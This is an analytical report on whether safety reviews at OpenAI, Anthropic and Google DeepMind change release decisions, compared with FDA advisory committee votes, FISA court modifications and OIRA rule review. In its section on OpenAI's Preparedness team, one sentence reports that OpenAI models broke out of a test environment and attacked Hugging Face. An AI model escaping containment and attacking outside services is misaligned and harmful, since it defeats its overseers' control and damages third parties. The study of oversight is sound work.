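# Measuring Whether AI Labs' Safety Reviews Change Release Decisions

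## How safety reviews and release decisions work at AI labs and at the FDA

Before a leading AI company releases a new model, its staff test the model for dangerous abilities and check the protections around it. This safety review ends in a recommendation to the people who decide on release, usually the chief executive and a few others. They can release the model with or without restrictions, delay it, or withhold it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind describe such a process in public policies, and they publish safety reports on the models they release.

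Outsiders cannot easily learn whether the review had any effect. In *Path to Astra* (2026), posted on 1 September, OpenAI wrote that the safeguards on its next model were good enough for release under its own rules, and that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened them. It did not name who had recommended release or who had decided on it, either in that post or in the *Safety overview* (2026) that accompanied the launch two days later. Readers of the two posts cannot tell whether the delay shows that someone inside the company had the power to block the release, or whether the schedule had slack in it and the reviewers approved a plan already made.

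The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs, has a longer record of reviews and decisions than the three AI labs. Before deciding, it often asks an advisory committee of outside experts to vote in public. Anyone can compare the vote with the decision, and researchers have done so for hundreds of votes. The labs publish nothing equivalent.

### Frontier models, capability thresholds and system cards

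A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable or close to it. Lawmakers have needed a more precise definition and have mostly based it on the computing power used in training. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, for example, covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. OpenAI does not tie its own review process to such thresholds, as it explains in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law.

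A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a lab's own policy calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what tools available in 2021 could give. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle for a biological threat without human help once connected to the right equipment. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of people killed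 or badly hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

No test directly measures what a model would do in a terrorist's hands, so evaluators use proxies, such as questions about troubleshooting laboratory work, and decide in advance what score they will treat as a warning. Someone must then judge whether the model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI calls this a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and as a precaution it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule that out. This judgment is therefore part of the review, and much of the later procedure depends on it.

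A system card, which Google calls a "model card", is the public safety report that a lab issues with a model. It usually gives test results for each area of risk, describes the safeguards and reports some weaknesses. In its summary of the card for GPT-6 Astra, for example, OpenAI disclosed that the model's written reasoning was a less reliable guide to misbehaviour than its predecessor's. Labs also revise cards after release. OpenAI (2026) added results from updated alignment tests to the Astra card on 22 September and an appendix on a new product a week later. But the lab writes the card itself and publishes it after deciding to release the model, and it can disclose the risks frankly without explaining how it came to accept them.

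### One model's path through OpenAI

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, governed OpenAI's releases until at least September 2026. In May 2026 the company called the framework the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026), and the definition of Critical that it applied to Astra in September follows Version 2 almost word for word. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but on 18 August 2026, when it already suspected that Astra had, it was still promising the update (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026).

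OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model that the company intends for outside use. It also covers powerful agents that only staff will use, and existing models when the company substantially changes the terms of access, for example by letting customers fine-tune them. In doubtful cases, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, decides whether the framework applies.

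Staff first run automated evaluations on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, using the highest settings and the best supporting software available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get from it. They send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group. The group can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend safeguards, or conclude that it has not and that no further action is needed. If the evidence is insufficient for either conclusion, the group can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside evaluators.

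For a model over a threshold, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could lead to severe harm, matches each one to safeguards, gives evidence that the safeguards work and estimates the remaining risk. OpenAI says it starts work on safeguards as soon as a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before the group has ruled on it. It also expects to reuse many safeguards, so most deployments may need few new ones. If the group passes such a model without changes, it may have had no influence, or it may have influenced the model's safeguards months earlier, when engineers built what they knew the group would ask for.

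The group then has three possible responses:

1. It is confident in the safeguards and recommends deployment.
2. It asks for further evidence that the safeguards work.
3. It finds the safeguards insufficient and recommends stronger ones, or different conditions of release, that would bring the risk down far enough.

OpenAI's safety group has no option to recommend flatly against releasing a model. The closest option is to object to releasing it as proposed, and OpenAI wants the group's requests to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still addressing the risk. Refusals at OpenAI will therefore tend to look like delays or restrictions, and an outsider who counts only cancelled models will miss most of them.

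The recommendation goes to OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, who makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. Leadership can act without the Safety Advisory Group, which has no power to "filibuster". A High model must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, but the chief executive or designee judges what is sufficient.

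The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above leadership. It can see the process, demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. A launch does not require the committee's approval and goes ahead unless the board intervenes. For Europe, the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited also oversees the most serious risks.

On paper, three parties could have said no to Astra's release: the group could have asked for more, the chief executive could have refused, and the board could have reversed the decision. OpenAI could probably tell from its own files whether anyone came close to using these powers. It commits to documenting the reports that go to the group and the group's decision and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary. It also promises to publish the scope of testing, the results for each area, its reasoning for the deployment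 decision and, for models over the High threshold, information about the safeguards, with redactions where it thinks them necessary. It does not promise to publish the group's recommendation or to say whether leadership followed it.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The Safety Advisory Group learns about a model largely from staff reports, so it matters who writes them. OpenAI created a dedicated Preparedness team for this work when it adopted the first version of its framework in December 2023, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. A public dispute over the team's fate began in the summer of 2026.

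In July, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reported that an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace the departing head of safety. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) summarised the Financial Times account. According to that account, senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate owners for biological risk and cybersecurity, and OpenAI described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing. The change came a few weeks after OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

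OpenAI denies this. A spokesperson told Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web had not asked OpenAI for comment before it published. When it added the denial on 18 August, the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

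Both accounts have specialists running separate areas of risk, so they overlap more than the word "disbanded" suggests. They differ on whether a team still brings those areas together. Constantin wrote that no single team now had the whole picture, while OpenAI points to one executive who oversees all the specialists. As late as May 2026, the company had listed a Head of Preparedness among the officers who could propose changes to its governance framework. Neither account describes a change to the formal process, in which the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and leadership decides. But a reorganisation could change the evidence the group receives, and how independent the people who prepare that evidence are from those who want the model released.

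### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has no standing committee like OpenAI's and relies mainly on Risk Reports, under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026. In these reports, which it publishes every three to six months, the company describes the dangers of its models, the protections in place, and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. Each report covers all the models publicly available at the time and some that only staff use, so the reports do not correspond to individual launches. When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it analyses that model's risks separately.

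Internal experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues criticise it, usually with some help from trusted outsiders. It then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. They judge whether the assessment is adequate and make the final decision on any development or release plans that follow from it. The officer is also responsible for approving relevant deployment decisions between reports. Anthropic does not say what happens if the two disagree.

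They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only afterwards. The Trust is a body of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and who choose some of its directors. The board and the Trust must both approve the report, however, if marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. This is Anthropic's term for the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose much the same risk.

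Under this arrangement, it is harder for an outsider to tell whether the review changed the decision than it is at OpenAI. At OpenAI one body recommends and another decides, so an outsider could in principle see them disagree, whereas at Anthropic the same two people approve the assessment and make the decision. They could send back a draft whose conclusion they disliked, and the published report would then show agreement. Anthropic does share unredacted reports with at least 200 employees and gives the internal feedback to the board and the Trust, so insiders would have a chance to notice if this happened.

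Crossing a threshold also has weaker consequences at Anthropic. Since a February 2026 rewrite, the company has kept two lists of measures for each threshold. It plans to take the measures on the first list itself. The second list is more demanding, and Anthropic recommends it to the whole industry but does not commit to following it unilaterally. The company commits to delaying its most capable models, as needed, in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, and it cannot yet argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor at that capability level can make such an argument, and its own protections lag behind theirs. In other situations, it says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

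Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches one needs a safety case, a structured argument that the company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The company can release the model generally only after the appropriate governance body finds the safety case adequate. The February 2025 version listed the likely bodies: two Google DeepMind councils, one for the safety of highly advanced AI and one for responsibility and safety more broadly, and a Google compliance council. The reviewers have more formal power than OpenAI's because release requires their approval. But the councils are internal, and Google does not publish their deliberations.

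| | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can stop a release | What the lab publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designated person | The decision-maker; the board, by reversing the decision | System card, with reasoning for the decision |
| Anthropic | Internal experts who draft the risk assessment | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two; the board and the Trust where marginal risk plays a major role | System card; Risk Report every three to six months |
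| Google DeepMind | Staff who prepare the safety case | Internal governance bodies | The same bodies | Model card; separate reports under its safety framework for some models |

### How FDA advisory committees work

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States files an application with its trial results. FDA staff, including physicians, statisticians and chemists, usually spend most of a year reviewing it. The agency may also call an advisory committee before making a decision. A senior official then approves the drug or sends the company a "complete response letter" explaining why the agency will not approve the application as it stands.

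The committees are standing panels, each covering its own field. The Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee, for example, covers cancer drugs. About a dozen people vote at a typical meeting. Most are academic physicians and scientists, but the voters also include a consumer representative and often a patient. An industry representative joins the discussion but doesn't vote. The FDA chooses the members, checks them for financial interests in the product, and can add temporary voting members when the panel lacks needed expertise.

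The FDA mostly decides for itself when to call an advisory committee meeting. It tends to call one when a product is the first of its kind, the trial results are ambiguous or there is a safety concern. Under a 2007 law, if a drug contains an active ingredient that the FDA has never approved, the agency must either take the drug to a committee before approving it or explain in its decision letter why it did not.

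A meeting usually lasts a day, and the public can watch. The FDA posts its own and the company's briefing documents at least two business days ahead. At the meeting, the FDA and the company present their evidence and take questions, and members of the public can speak. The committee then discusses questions the FDA has drafted and votes on some of them. A question might be whether the trials have shown that the drug works, or whether its benefits outweigh its risks for a particular group of patients. Members vote yes or no, or abstain. They all vote at the same time so that nobody can see how others voted before deciding, and afterwards each member gives reasons for the record.

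The vote does not bind the FDA. Its regulations leave the commissioner "sole discretion" over what to do with the advice, though lower-ranking officials usually make the decision, often weeks or months after the meeting. They may approve a drug the committee voted against or reject one it supported. They may also approve a drug for fewer patients than the company wanted, which would count as a yes in a simple tally of matches between votes and decisions.

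An FDA advisory committee resembles OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group in that the decision-makers choose the advisers and can ignore their advice. But the FDA's advisers vote publicly before the decision, so anyone can see when the agency disagrees with them. The Safety Advisory Group also consists of company insiders, which makes it more like the FDA's own review staff than a panel of outside academics. Finally, the FDA does not sell the drugs it approves, whereas a lab's chief executive decides whether to release the lab's own product.

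## What it means for a review to change a decision

A safety review changes a decision if the people in charge would have decided differently about the same model without it. Its influence is the difference between the actual decision and that hypothetical one. OpenAI's delay to Astra, for example, counts as influence only if executives would have launched earlier without the review, and in that case it counts even if nobody overruled anyone.

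Nobody can observe both the decision a lab makes with a safety review and the one it would have made without it, because the lab launches a given model only once. Doctors have the same problem when a patient takes a drug and recovers, since the patient might have recovered anyway. Medical researchers estimate a drug's average effect by comparing many patients who took it with many similar patients who did not, though they still cannot tell what it did for any one person. An outsider studying AI labs cannot easily use this method, because a lab like OpenAI reviews every frontier model it intends to release and so has no unreviewed launches for comparison.

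For each model, let R be the reviewers' recommendation, D1 the decision leaders made after the review, and D0 the decision they would have made without it. Concordance is the share of models for which D1 matches R. Influence is the share for which D1 differs from D0. An outsider with perfect records of R and D1 for every model could calculate concordance exactly but not influence, because they would have no information about D0.

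"Without the review" can also mean several things. It could mean that the lab cancels the final assessment a week before launch, when engineers have already built safeguards to satisfy it, or that the lab never had a review process, in which case the engineers might not have built those safeguards. Reviewers also give leaders both test results and a recommendation, and leaders might change their plans because of the results but ignore the recommendation. Any estimate of the review's influence therefore depends on whether the estimator imagines removing the final assessment, the whole process, the test results, or the recommendation.

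Influence is also different from power. The political theorist Keith Dowding, in a passage quoted in *Power and luck* (2012), treats power as a disposition, which people keep when other people's wishes change. How often they get their way depends partly on what everyone else wants, and Dowding calls that part luck. A safety committee with a real veto has no influence in a year when the lab's leaders propose only launches it would have allowed, but it would have had influence if they had proposed something worse. A run of approvals is therefore equally weak evidence that a committee is powerless and that it could stop a launch the leaders badly wanted.

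### Four ways a review can change a release

The most obvious way for a review to change a decision is to stop the proposed action, but even a stop can be missing from the record. This probably happened in 2025 at the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules on government requests to conduct surveillance and searches for foreign intelligence. The Department of Justice (2026) told Congress that the government had filed 254 final applications for surveillance or searches that year. The courts' administrative office, which also counts drafts that the government abandoned after learning that the court would refuse them, reported 257 applications and three complete denials. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the government dropped three requests before filing them in final form, so a count of final applications would miss them.

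A review can also delay a release. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) reports that, among new drugs the FDA eventually approved, the median wait for approval was 74 days after an advisory committee voted in favour and 700 days after one voted against. For six drugs, a committee voted no at one meeting and yes at a later one, and the FDA approved all six after the second meeting. A list of final outcomes would show the six approvals but not the earlier refusals. The votes, however, did not necessarily cause the delays, because drugs with weak evidence attract negative votes, and the FDA might have held many of them back for further trials whatever its advisers said.

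Changes to the terms of a release are harder to see, because the product still comes out. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, reviews important draft regulations before federal agencies publish them. GAO's *Rulemaking* (2003), an audit by the investigative arm of Congress, gives several examples of rules that changed during this review. At OIRA's suggestion, the Environmental Protection Agency removed manganese from a list of hazardous constituents in a rule on waste. It also gave existing power plants more flexible ways to limit the environmental harm from their cooling water intakes, with somewhat smaller expected benefits at a much lower cost. The equivalent at an AI lab would be offering a model only to vetted customers when leaders had meant to offer it to everyone, or releasing it with an extra layer of monitoring.

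The fourth way is anticipation, in which developers fix a problem before the reviewers see it. Some agencies have said they leave certain provisions out of draft rules because they expect OIRA to object, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Rulemaking* (2011). Others show OIRA staff early drafts informally. John Graham, who became head of OIRA in July 2001, encouraged them to do so, and said agencies that waited until the last minute were "rolling the dice". In his first eight months, OIRA sent 21 rules back to the agencies, more than in the previous seven years combined. In the next 15 months, it sent back only two of more than 850.

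OIRA officials attributed the drop in returned rules to agencies submitting better ones. If they were right, the office had a large influence even while it was returning almost nothing. But OIRA may instead have become more lenient, and the number of returned rules is consistent with either explanation.

Reviewers also anticipate how decision-makers will respond. A safety committee that expects the chief executive to reject a six-month delay may ask for two weeks, or for nothing. Its recommendation will then match the decision only because the committee gave up some of its influence by adjusting to the chief executive. Anticipation by developers instead hides influence that a review does have.

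### Why advisers and decision-makers agree

The FDA's decisions match its advisory committees' votes in the great majority of cases. Daval and colleagues offer three possible reasons: the advisers often convince the agency, they accurately predict what it was going to do anyway, or the agency organises the committee to favour the decision it wants. A fourth possibility is that advisers and officials independently reach the same conclusion from the same evidence.

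When the evidence is clear, the FDA and its advisory committees surely agree partly because they see the same evidence. If a trial shows that a drug greatly prolongs life, the committee will vote for it and the FDA will approve it, and each would have done the same without the other. But the FDA tends to call committees for harder cases, on which informed people often disagree, so shared evidence alone is a less convincing explanation in those cases.

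Reviewers can predict a decision without acting in bad faith. An experienced reader of the FDA's briefing documents may be able to tell which way the staff lean. Reviewers at a lab work in the same company as the executives, so they probably know a good deal about the launch plan before they start writing. Leaders who appoint their own advisers, as OpenAI's do, could also arrange the advice they get by choosing agreeable people, and then they might never have to reject a recommendation.

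Persuasion is the only one of these explanations that implies the advice changed the decision. All of them could apply to the same organisation, since advisers might persuade officials about one drug and guess what they intend for the next. To tell the explanations apart, a researcher would want to know what the decision-maker intended before hearing the advice.

Researchers have seldom tried to separate agreement from influence. Forrest, Lodge and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, reviewed 15 empirical studies and warned that committee votes can closely match FDA decisions even if the votes have no effect on them. They found only one study designed to estimate the votes' influence, which used data from 1997 to 2006 and modelled both the FDA's choice to consult a committee and its final decision (Lavertu and Weimer, 2011).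 Lavertu and Weimer controlled for other product features and found that a larger share of yes votes was associated with a higher chance of approval and, in a separate model, with faster approval.

That is some evidence that advisers persuade officials, but it is weaker than an experiment would provide, because both know details of the trials that are hard to reduce to variables. If both groups find those details convincing, the share of yes votes will predict approval even if no official has listened to the committee.

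### Two labs with the same record

A lab's release decisions can match its reviewers' recommendations whether or not the reviews changed those decisions. Suppose a lab reviews 20 models. In World A, its leaders plan to release 19 and shelve one because it costs too much to run, and the reviewers endorse that plan. In World B, the leaders want to release all 20 unchanged. The reviewers oppose releasing one and demand changes to eight others, and the leaders do what the reviewers ask each time.

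| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' plan before the review | Release 19, shelve one for cost | Release all 20 as they stand |
| Reviewers' recommendation | Release 19, shelve one | Release 11 as they stand, change eight, stop one |
| Final decision | Same as the recommendation | Same as the recommendation |
| Agreement | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Influence | 0 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Modification rate | 0 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

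From outside, the two labs look identical. Each has released 19 models and dropped one, and each can truthfully say that it has never gone against its safety reviewers. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement after correcting for chance, also equals 1 (perfect agreement) in both worlds. But the review in World A only ratified what would have happened anyway.

The modification rate is the share of reviewed cases that changed because of the review before leaders approved them. It does distinguish the two worlds, since it is zero in World A and 40 per cent in World B. The World B figure includes eight cases rather than nine because it excludes the model that the review stopped, so an outsider would also want a count of stopped models.

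A review that changes more decisions can even score lower on agreement. Suppose the leaders in World B refuse one of the eight changes and release that model as it stands. Agreement falls to 19 of 20, and the lab now has an override on its record. The review has still changed seven decisions, while the review in World A changed none and has a perfect score.

After a few years in World B, the developers have learned what the reviewers will demand, so they make the eight changes themselves and never put forward the model that the review would have stopped. The reviewers approve all 19 models they receive without comment, so agreement is perfect and the modification rate is zero, just as in World A. Cancelling any one of these reviews would not change that launch. But if the lab abolished the process, its developers would have less reason to make the changes, and the models they put forward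 might come to look like the 20 that the leaders first wanted to release.

These counts give a cancelled model the same weight as a modest change in safeguards. They also do not show whether the changes made anyone safer, since a review can make a decision worse.

### Counting changes instead of verdicts

Walton (2013), then the surveillance court's presiding judge, told Congress in letters that the government had often altered or abandoned requests before submitting a final application. He was responding to the charge that the court approves everything. Press reports often cited its approval rate of more than 99 per cent, which he said covered only final applications.

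By his account, the government must normally submit a draft at least seven days before it wants a ruling. A lawyer on the court's staff reads it, often telephones the Justice Department with questions, and writes an analysis for the judge on duty that week. The judge forms a preliminary view, which the staff pass on to the government. The government can then add information, amend the request, ask for a hearing, proceed without changes, or drop the request. It usually knows what the judge thinks before it files a final application, so a high approval rate at that stage is unsurprising.

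The court began counting changes in 2013. Walton reported that from July to September of that year, 24.4 per cent of matters involved substantive changes as a result of the court's questions or actions, not counting corrections of typing errors. The common summary that the court changes about a quarter of requests is therefore fair, with two qualifications. The figure covers only three months, although Walton had "every reason to believe" they were typical. It also combines changes to the powers the court granted with changes to the information the government supplied, and the court might authorise exactly the same surveillance after a request's supporting facts were improved. Walton conceded that it could be "a judgment call" whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone had caused it. The law professor Stephen Vladeck, quoted by the technology news site CIO, called the data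 "practically useless" without a better sense of what the court had objected to.

Later figures use a stricter definition, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts now counts a modification when the court changes the order the government proposed, for example by shortening the surveillance, redefining the target, adding a duty to report back, or altering the limits on what the government may do with the information it collects. Unlike the 2013 figure, this count excludes cases in which the government only added facts to its application.

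On this definition, the court modified 64 of 308 applications for electronic surveillance or physical searches in 2024, or 21 per cent, and partly denied another 15. That fits an estimate by Judge James Boasberg, a former member of the court, which Law360's *US judge says FISA court not rubber stamp for US intelligence agencies* reports as "about 20 percent". In 2025 the court modified 82 of 257 applications, or 32 per cent, partly denied 15 and refused three. These totals don't show whether the judges had become stricter or the government's drafts had become worse.

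The measured rate at which reviews change decisions depends heavily on which draft is the starting point. When the Department of Justice counted only changes made to final applications for electronic surveillance in 2025, it found eight in 250, or about 3 per cent. Measured from the first draft, the rate is roughly ten times as high. A lab that reported how often its reviewers changed a launch plan could produce a similarly wide range of answers, depending on whether it started from the engineers' first proposal or the version submitted for final sign-off.

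OIRA's figures are higher still but less meaningful, because it records a rule as "consistent with change" if the text differs in any way between submission and the end of the review. The share of reviewed rules with changes rose from 37 per cent in 1994 to 79 per cent in 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2024 it was 88 per cent, or 486 of 554 reviews, according to the counts in Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules*. In 2025 it fell to 72 per cent, or 325 of 450, mainly because agencies withdrew 71 rules in January, the month a new administration took office. Among the rules OIRA cleared that year, 93 per cent had changed.

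Part of the long-term rise comes from a change in what OIRA reviews. GAO found that of the 19,984 draft rules OIRA examined between January 1981 and May 1989, only 16.4 per cent went through with changes and 77 per cent without. In those years OIRA reviewed nearly every rule from the agencies it supervised, including many routine ones. Since late 1993 it has concentrated on significant rules, which give reviewers more to dispute. A lab could likewise raise its modification rate if it stopped sending its reviewers minor updates, without changing how it treats any important model.

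The "consistent with change" label covers changes that the agency made on its own initiative, and even corrected spelling, although Ballotpedia explains it as meaning that OIRA made changes to the rule. GAO examined the files on 71 rules that OIRA had recorded as changed between July 2001 and June 2002, all from nine health, safety and environmental agencies. OIRA had suggested significant changes to 17 of them, fewer than a quarter, affecting the rule's scope, its impact, or its estimated costs and benefits. For 34 others, its main suggestions concerned the explanatory text or asked the agency to invite public comment on some point. For the remaining 20, it had suggested only minor edits or nothing at all.

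Even a significant change that is clearly attributed to a review might have happened without it. An agency may already have decided to narrow a rule when OIRA asks for it, or another party may have supplied the idea. Steel manufacturers and a chemical company had lobbied OIRA against listing manganese before OIRA raised the matter with the EPA. GAO could not determine whether the lobbying had affected OIRA, which might have reached the same view on its own. The same problem would arise at a lab if the safety reviewers asked for a restriction that the company's lawyers had already requested. The restriction would appear in the log as a result of the safety review, and only someone who knew the earlier plan could tell whether the review had caused it.

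The files also left out some of OIRA's influence. OIRA staff can comment on drafts for weeks or months before a formal review that lasts as little as one day, and agencies did not have to disclose what they changed before the formal review began. GAO recommended that agencies disclose those changes and that OIRA's database distinguish rules OIRA had substantively changed from all others. The White House budget office disagreed with most of the audit's recommendations. The counts for January 2026 still put every changed rule, 45 of the 52 reviewed that month, in a single category.

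## How often the FDA follows its advisory committees

Researchers who compared several years of advisory committee votes with the FDA's decisions found agreement rates of 72 to 88 per cent. Audrey Zhang, who led the largest of these studies, told BioWorld that she had often heard a higher figure, "more than 90%". The studies cover different years, but much of the spread probably comes from differences in which votes the researchers included and how long they waited for the FDA's decision.

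### The published counts

The lowest rate of agreement comes from Tapley, Lurie and Wolfe (2006), in *Suboptimum Use of FDA Drug Advisory Committees*, a letter to the Lancet from the consumer group Public Citizen. They coded votes from 2001 to 2004 as favourable or unfavourable to the drug, then looked up what the FDA did in the next 12 months. The FDA acted against 20 of 71 votes, or 28 per cent. Daval and colleagues cite this figure as covering new drug approvals from 1997 to 2006, but Tapley and colleagues used meetings from that longer period only for other statistics. Because there were so few votes, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the disagreement rate is wide, from about 18 to 40 per cent.

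Ma, Singh and two colleagues, writing for the consultancy McKinsey, found much more agreement in *FDA Advisory Committee Outcomes*, which covers a period that includes those four years. They identified 190 meetings between 2001 and 2010 that were each about a single application for a new drug. The members voted on whether the FDA should approve the drug at 63 of these meetings, and at the rest they voted on other questions or did not vote. The FDA approved 43 of the 49 drugs that a majority endorsed (88 per cent) and did not approve 12 of the 14 that lacked a majority (86 per cent), so it agreed with 55 of the 63 votes. Ma and colleagues give no time limit for the FDA's decision. If they applied none, a drug that the FDA rejected at first and approved three years later would match its favourable vote, whereas Tapley and colleagues would have recorded a disagreement. Ma and colleagues also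 left out the meetings whose votes were hardest to translate into a yes or a no.

Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) assembled the largest sample, 376 votes from 2008 to 2015, and included medical devices as well as drugs. Of these votes, 271 concerned new products, 78 new uses for existing products, and 27 safety measures such as new warnings. The FDA's action within a year differed from the recommendation in 83 cases, or 22 per cent. To get one recommendation from each meeting, the researchers had to choose a single question put to a vote. Zhang told Brennan (2019), in *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*, that this missed cases in which members voted one way but expressed hesitation.

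Daval and colleagues compared 298 committee votes on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021 with the FDA's actions as of 30 November 2022, and found that 262 (88 per cent) matched. They excluded ties, cases they could not classify, and votes that the committee replaced with a later vote on the same drug. If a committee voted on several uses of a drug and supported any of them, the researchers counted the vote as positive. They could not systematically check whether the FDA approved a new drug for the same patients the committee had in mind, so a much narrower approval would count as agreement.

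*Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that the FDA followed the committee's recommendation within 12 months in 75 of 88 drug cases, or 85 per cent. The study counted three tied votes as disagreements, and excluding them would raise the rate to 88 per cent.

The other study comes from 3D Communications, a firm that prepares companies for committee meetings. Gingery (2023), in *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions*, reported its results for 133 meetings on drugs and devices from 2017 to 2022. The firm counted the FDA's first decision after the meeting, even if the agency later reversed it, and found that this decision matched the committee's advice 86 per cent of the time. The FDA rejected 12 products that committees had supported and approved six that they had opposed.

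| Study | Votes | Sample | When the FDA's decision counts | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tapley and colleagues | 2001–2004 | 71 votes on drugs | Within 12 months | 72% |
| Ma and colleagues | 2001–2010 | 63 votes on approving new drugs | No limit stated | 87% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2008–2015 | 376 votes on drugs and devices | Within one year | 78% |
| Daval and colleagues | 2010–2021 | 298 votes on drugs | By 30 November 2022 | 88% |
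| Chaudhry and colleagues | 2017–2021 | 88 votes on drugs | Within 12 months | 85% |
| 3D Communications, reported by Gingery | 2017–2022 | 133 meetings on drugs and devices | First decision after the meeting | 86% |

The evidence that disagreement is becoming rarer is weak. Gingery drew that conclusion by comparing the last of the figures above with Zhang's 78 per cent. However, the 3D study covered decisions on applications, while Zhang's total includes 27 votes on safety measures, and the FDA went against 13 of those. Without them, agreement in Zhang's data rises to 80 per cent. With samples of this size, chance could have produced the remaining gap of six or seven points. Daval and colleagues saw no steady change between 2010 and 2021, although agreement in 2014 was only 73 per cent.

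### Agreement beyond chance

Two bodies that both say yes most of the time will often agree by chance. If a committee supported every drug it reviewed and the FDA approved 86 per cent of them, they would agree 86 per cent of the time, even though the committee had not distinguished good drugs from bad ones. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible improvement over chance agreement the two bodies achieved.

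Daval and colleagues give the figures needed to calculate it for new drugs, one year after the vote:

| | FDA approved | FDA did not approve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee voted in favour | 127 | 22 | 149 |
| Committee voted against | 8 | 58 | 66 |
| Total | 135 | 80 | 215 |

The votes and decisions matched for 127 + 58 = 185 of the 215 drugs, or 86.0 per cent. To find the chance level, suppose that the FDA had approved the same number of drugs but paid no attention to anything the committees also noticed. Committees supported 69.3 per cent of the drugs and the FDA approved 62.8 per cent, so both would have said yes to 0.693 × 0.628, or 43.5 per cent of them. Both would have said no to 0.307 × 0.372, or 11.4 per cent. Chance agreement is the sum of the two, 54.9 per cent. Kappa is then:

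(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.860 − 0.549) ÷ (1 − 0.549) = 0.69

Agreement between the FDA and its committees was therefore a little over two thirds of the way from chance to perfect. The table in Ma and colleagues gives nearly the same kappa, 0.67.

Kappa is lower in Zhang's data. MedCity News reported that the FDA was stricter than the committee after 23 per cent of favourable votes and less strict after 19 per cent of unfavourable ones. Brennan lists 62 stricter decisions and 21 less strict ones, which imply about 265 favourable votes and 110 unfavourable ones at those rates, and a kappa of about 0.52. Zhang's raw agreement rate is eight points below Daval's at one year, but the difference is larger after correcting for agreement expected by chance.

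Correcting for chance agreement would matter more at an AI lab whose reviewers endorse almost everything. Suppose reviewers endorsed 95 per cent of models and executives released 95 per cent, both choosing independently at random. They would agree on about 90 per cent of models, more than any of the FDA studies found, but kappa would be zero.

### How the follow-up window changes the result

Besides the one-year table, Daval and colleagues produced a second table for new drugs that counts every approval up to 30 November 2022. This gave the FDA from about one to nearly 13 years after a vote to approve the drug. They dropped eight votes from the second table because a committee had later voted again on the same drug.

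| New drugs, 2010–2021 | One year after the vote | By 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved after a positive vote | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Not approved after a negative vote | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Overall agreement | 185 of 215 (86%) | 182 of 207 (88%) |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Disagreements in which the FDA was stricter | 22 of 30 (73%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |

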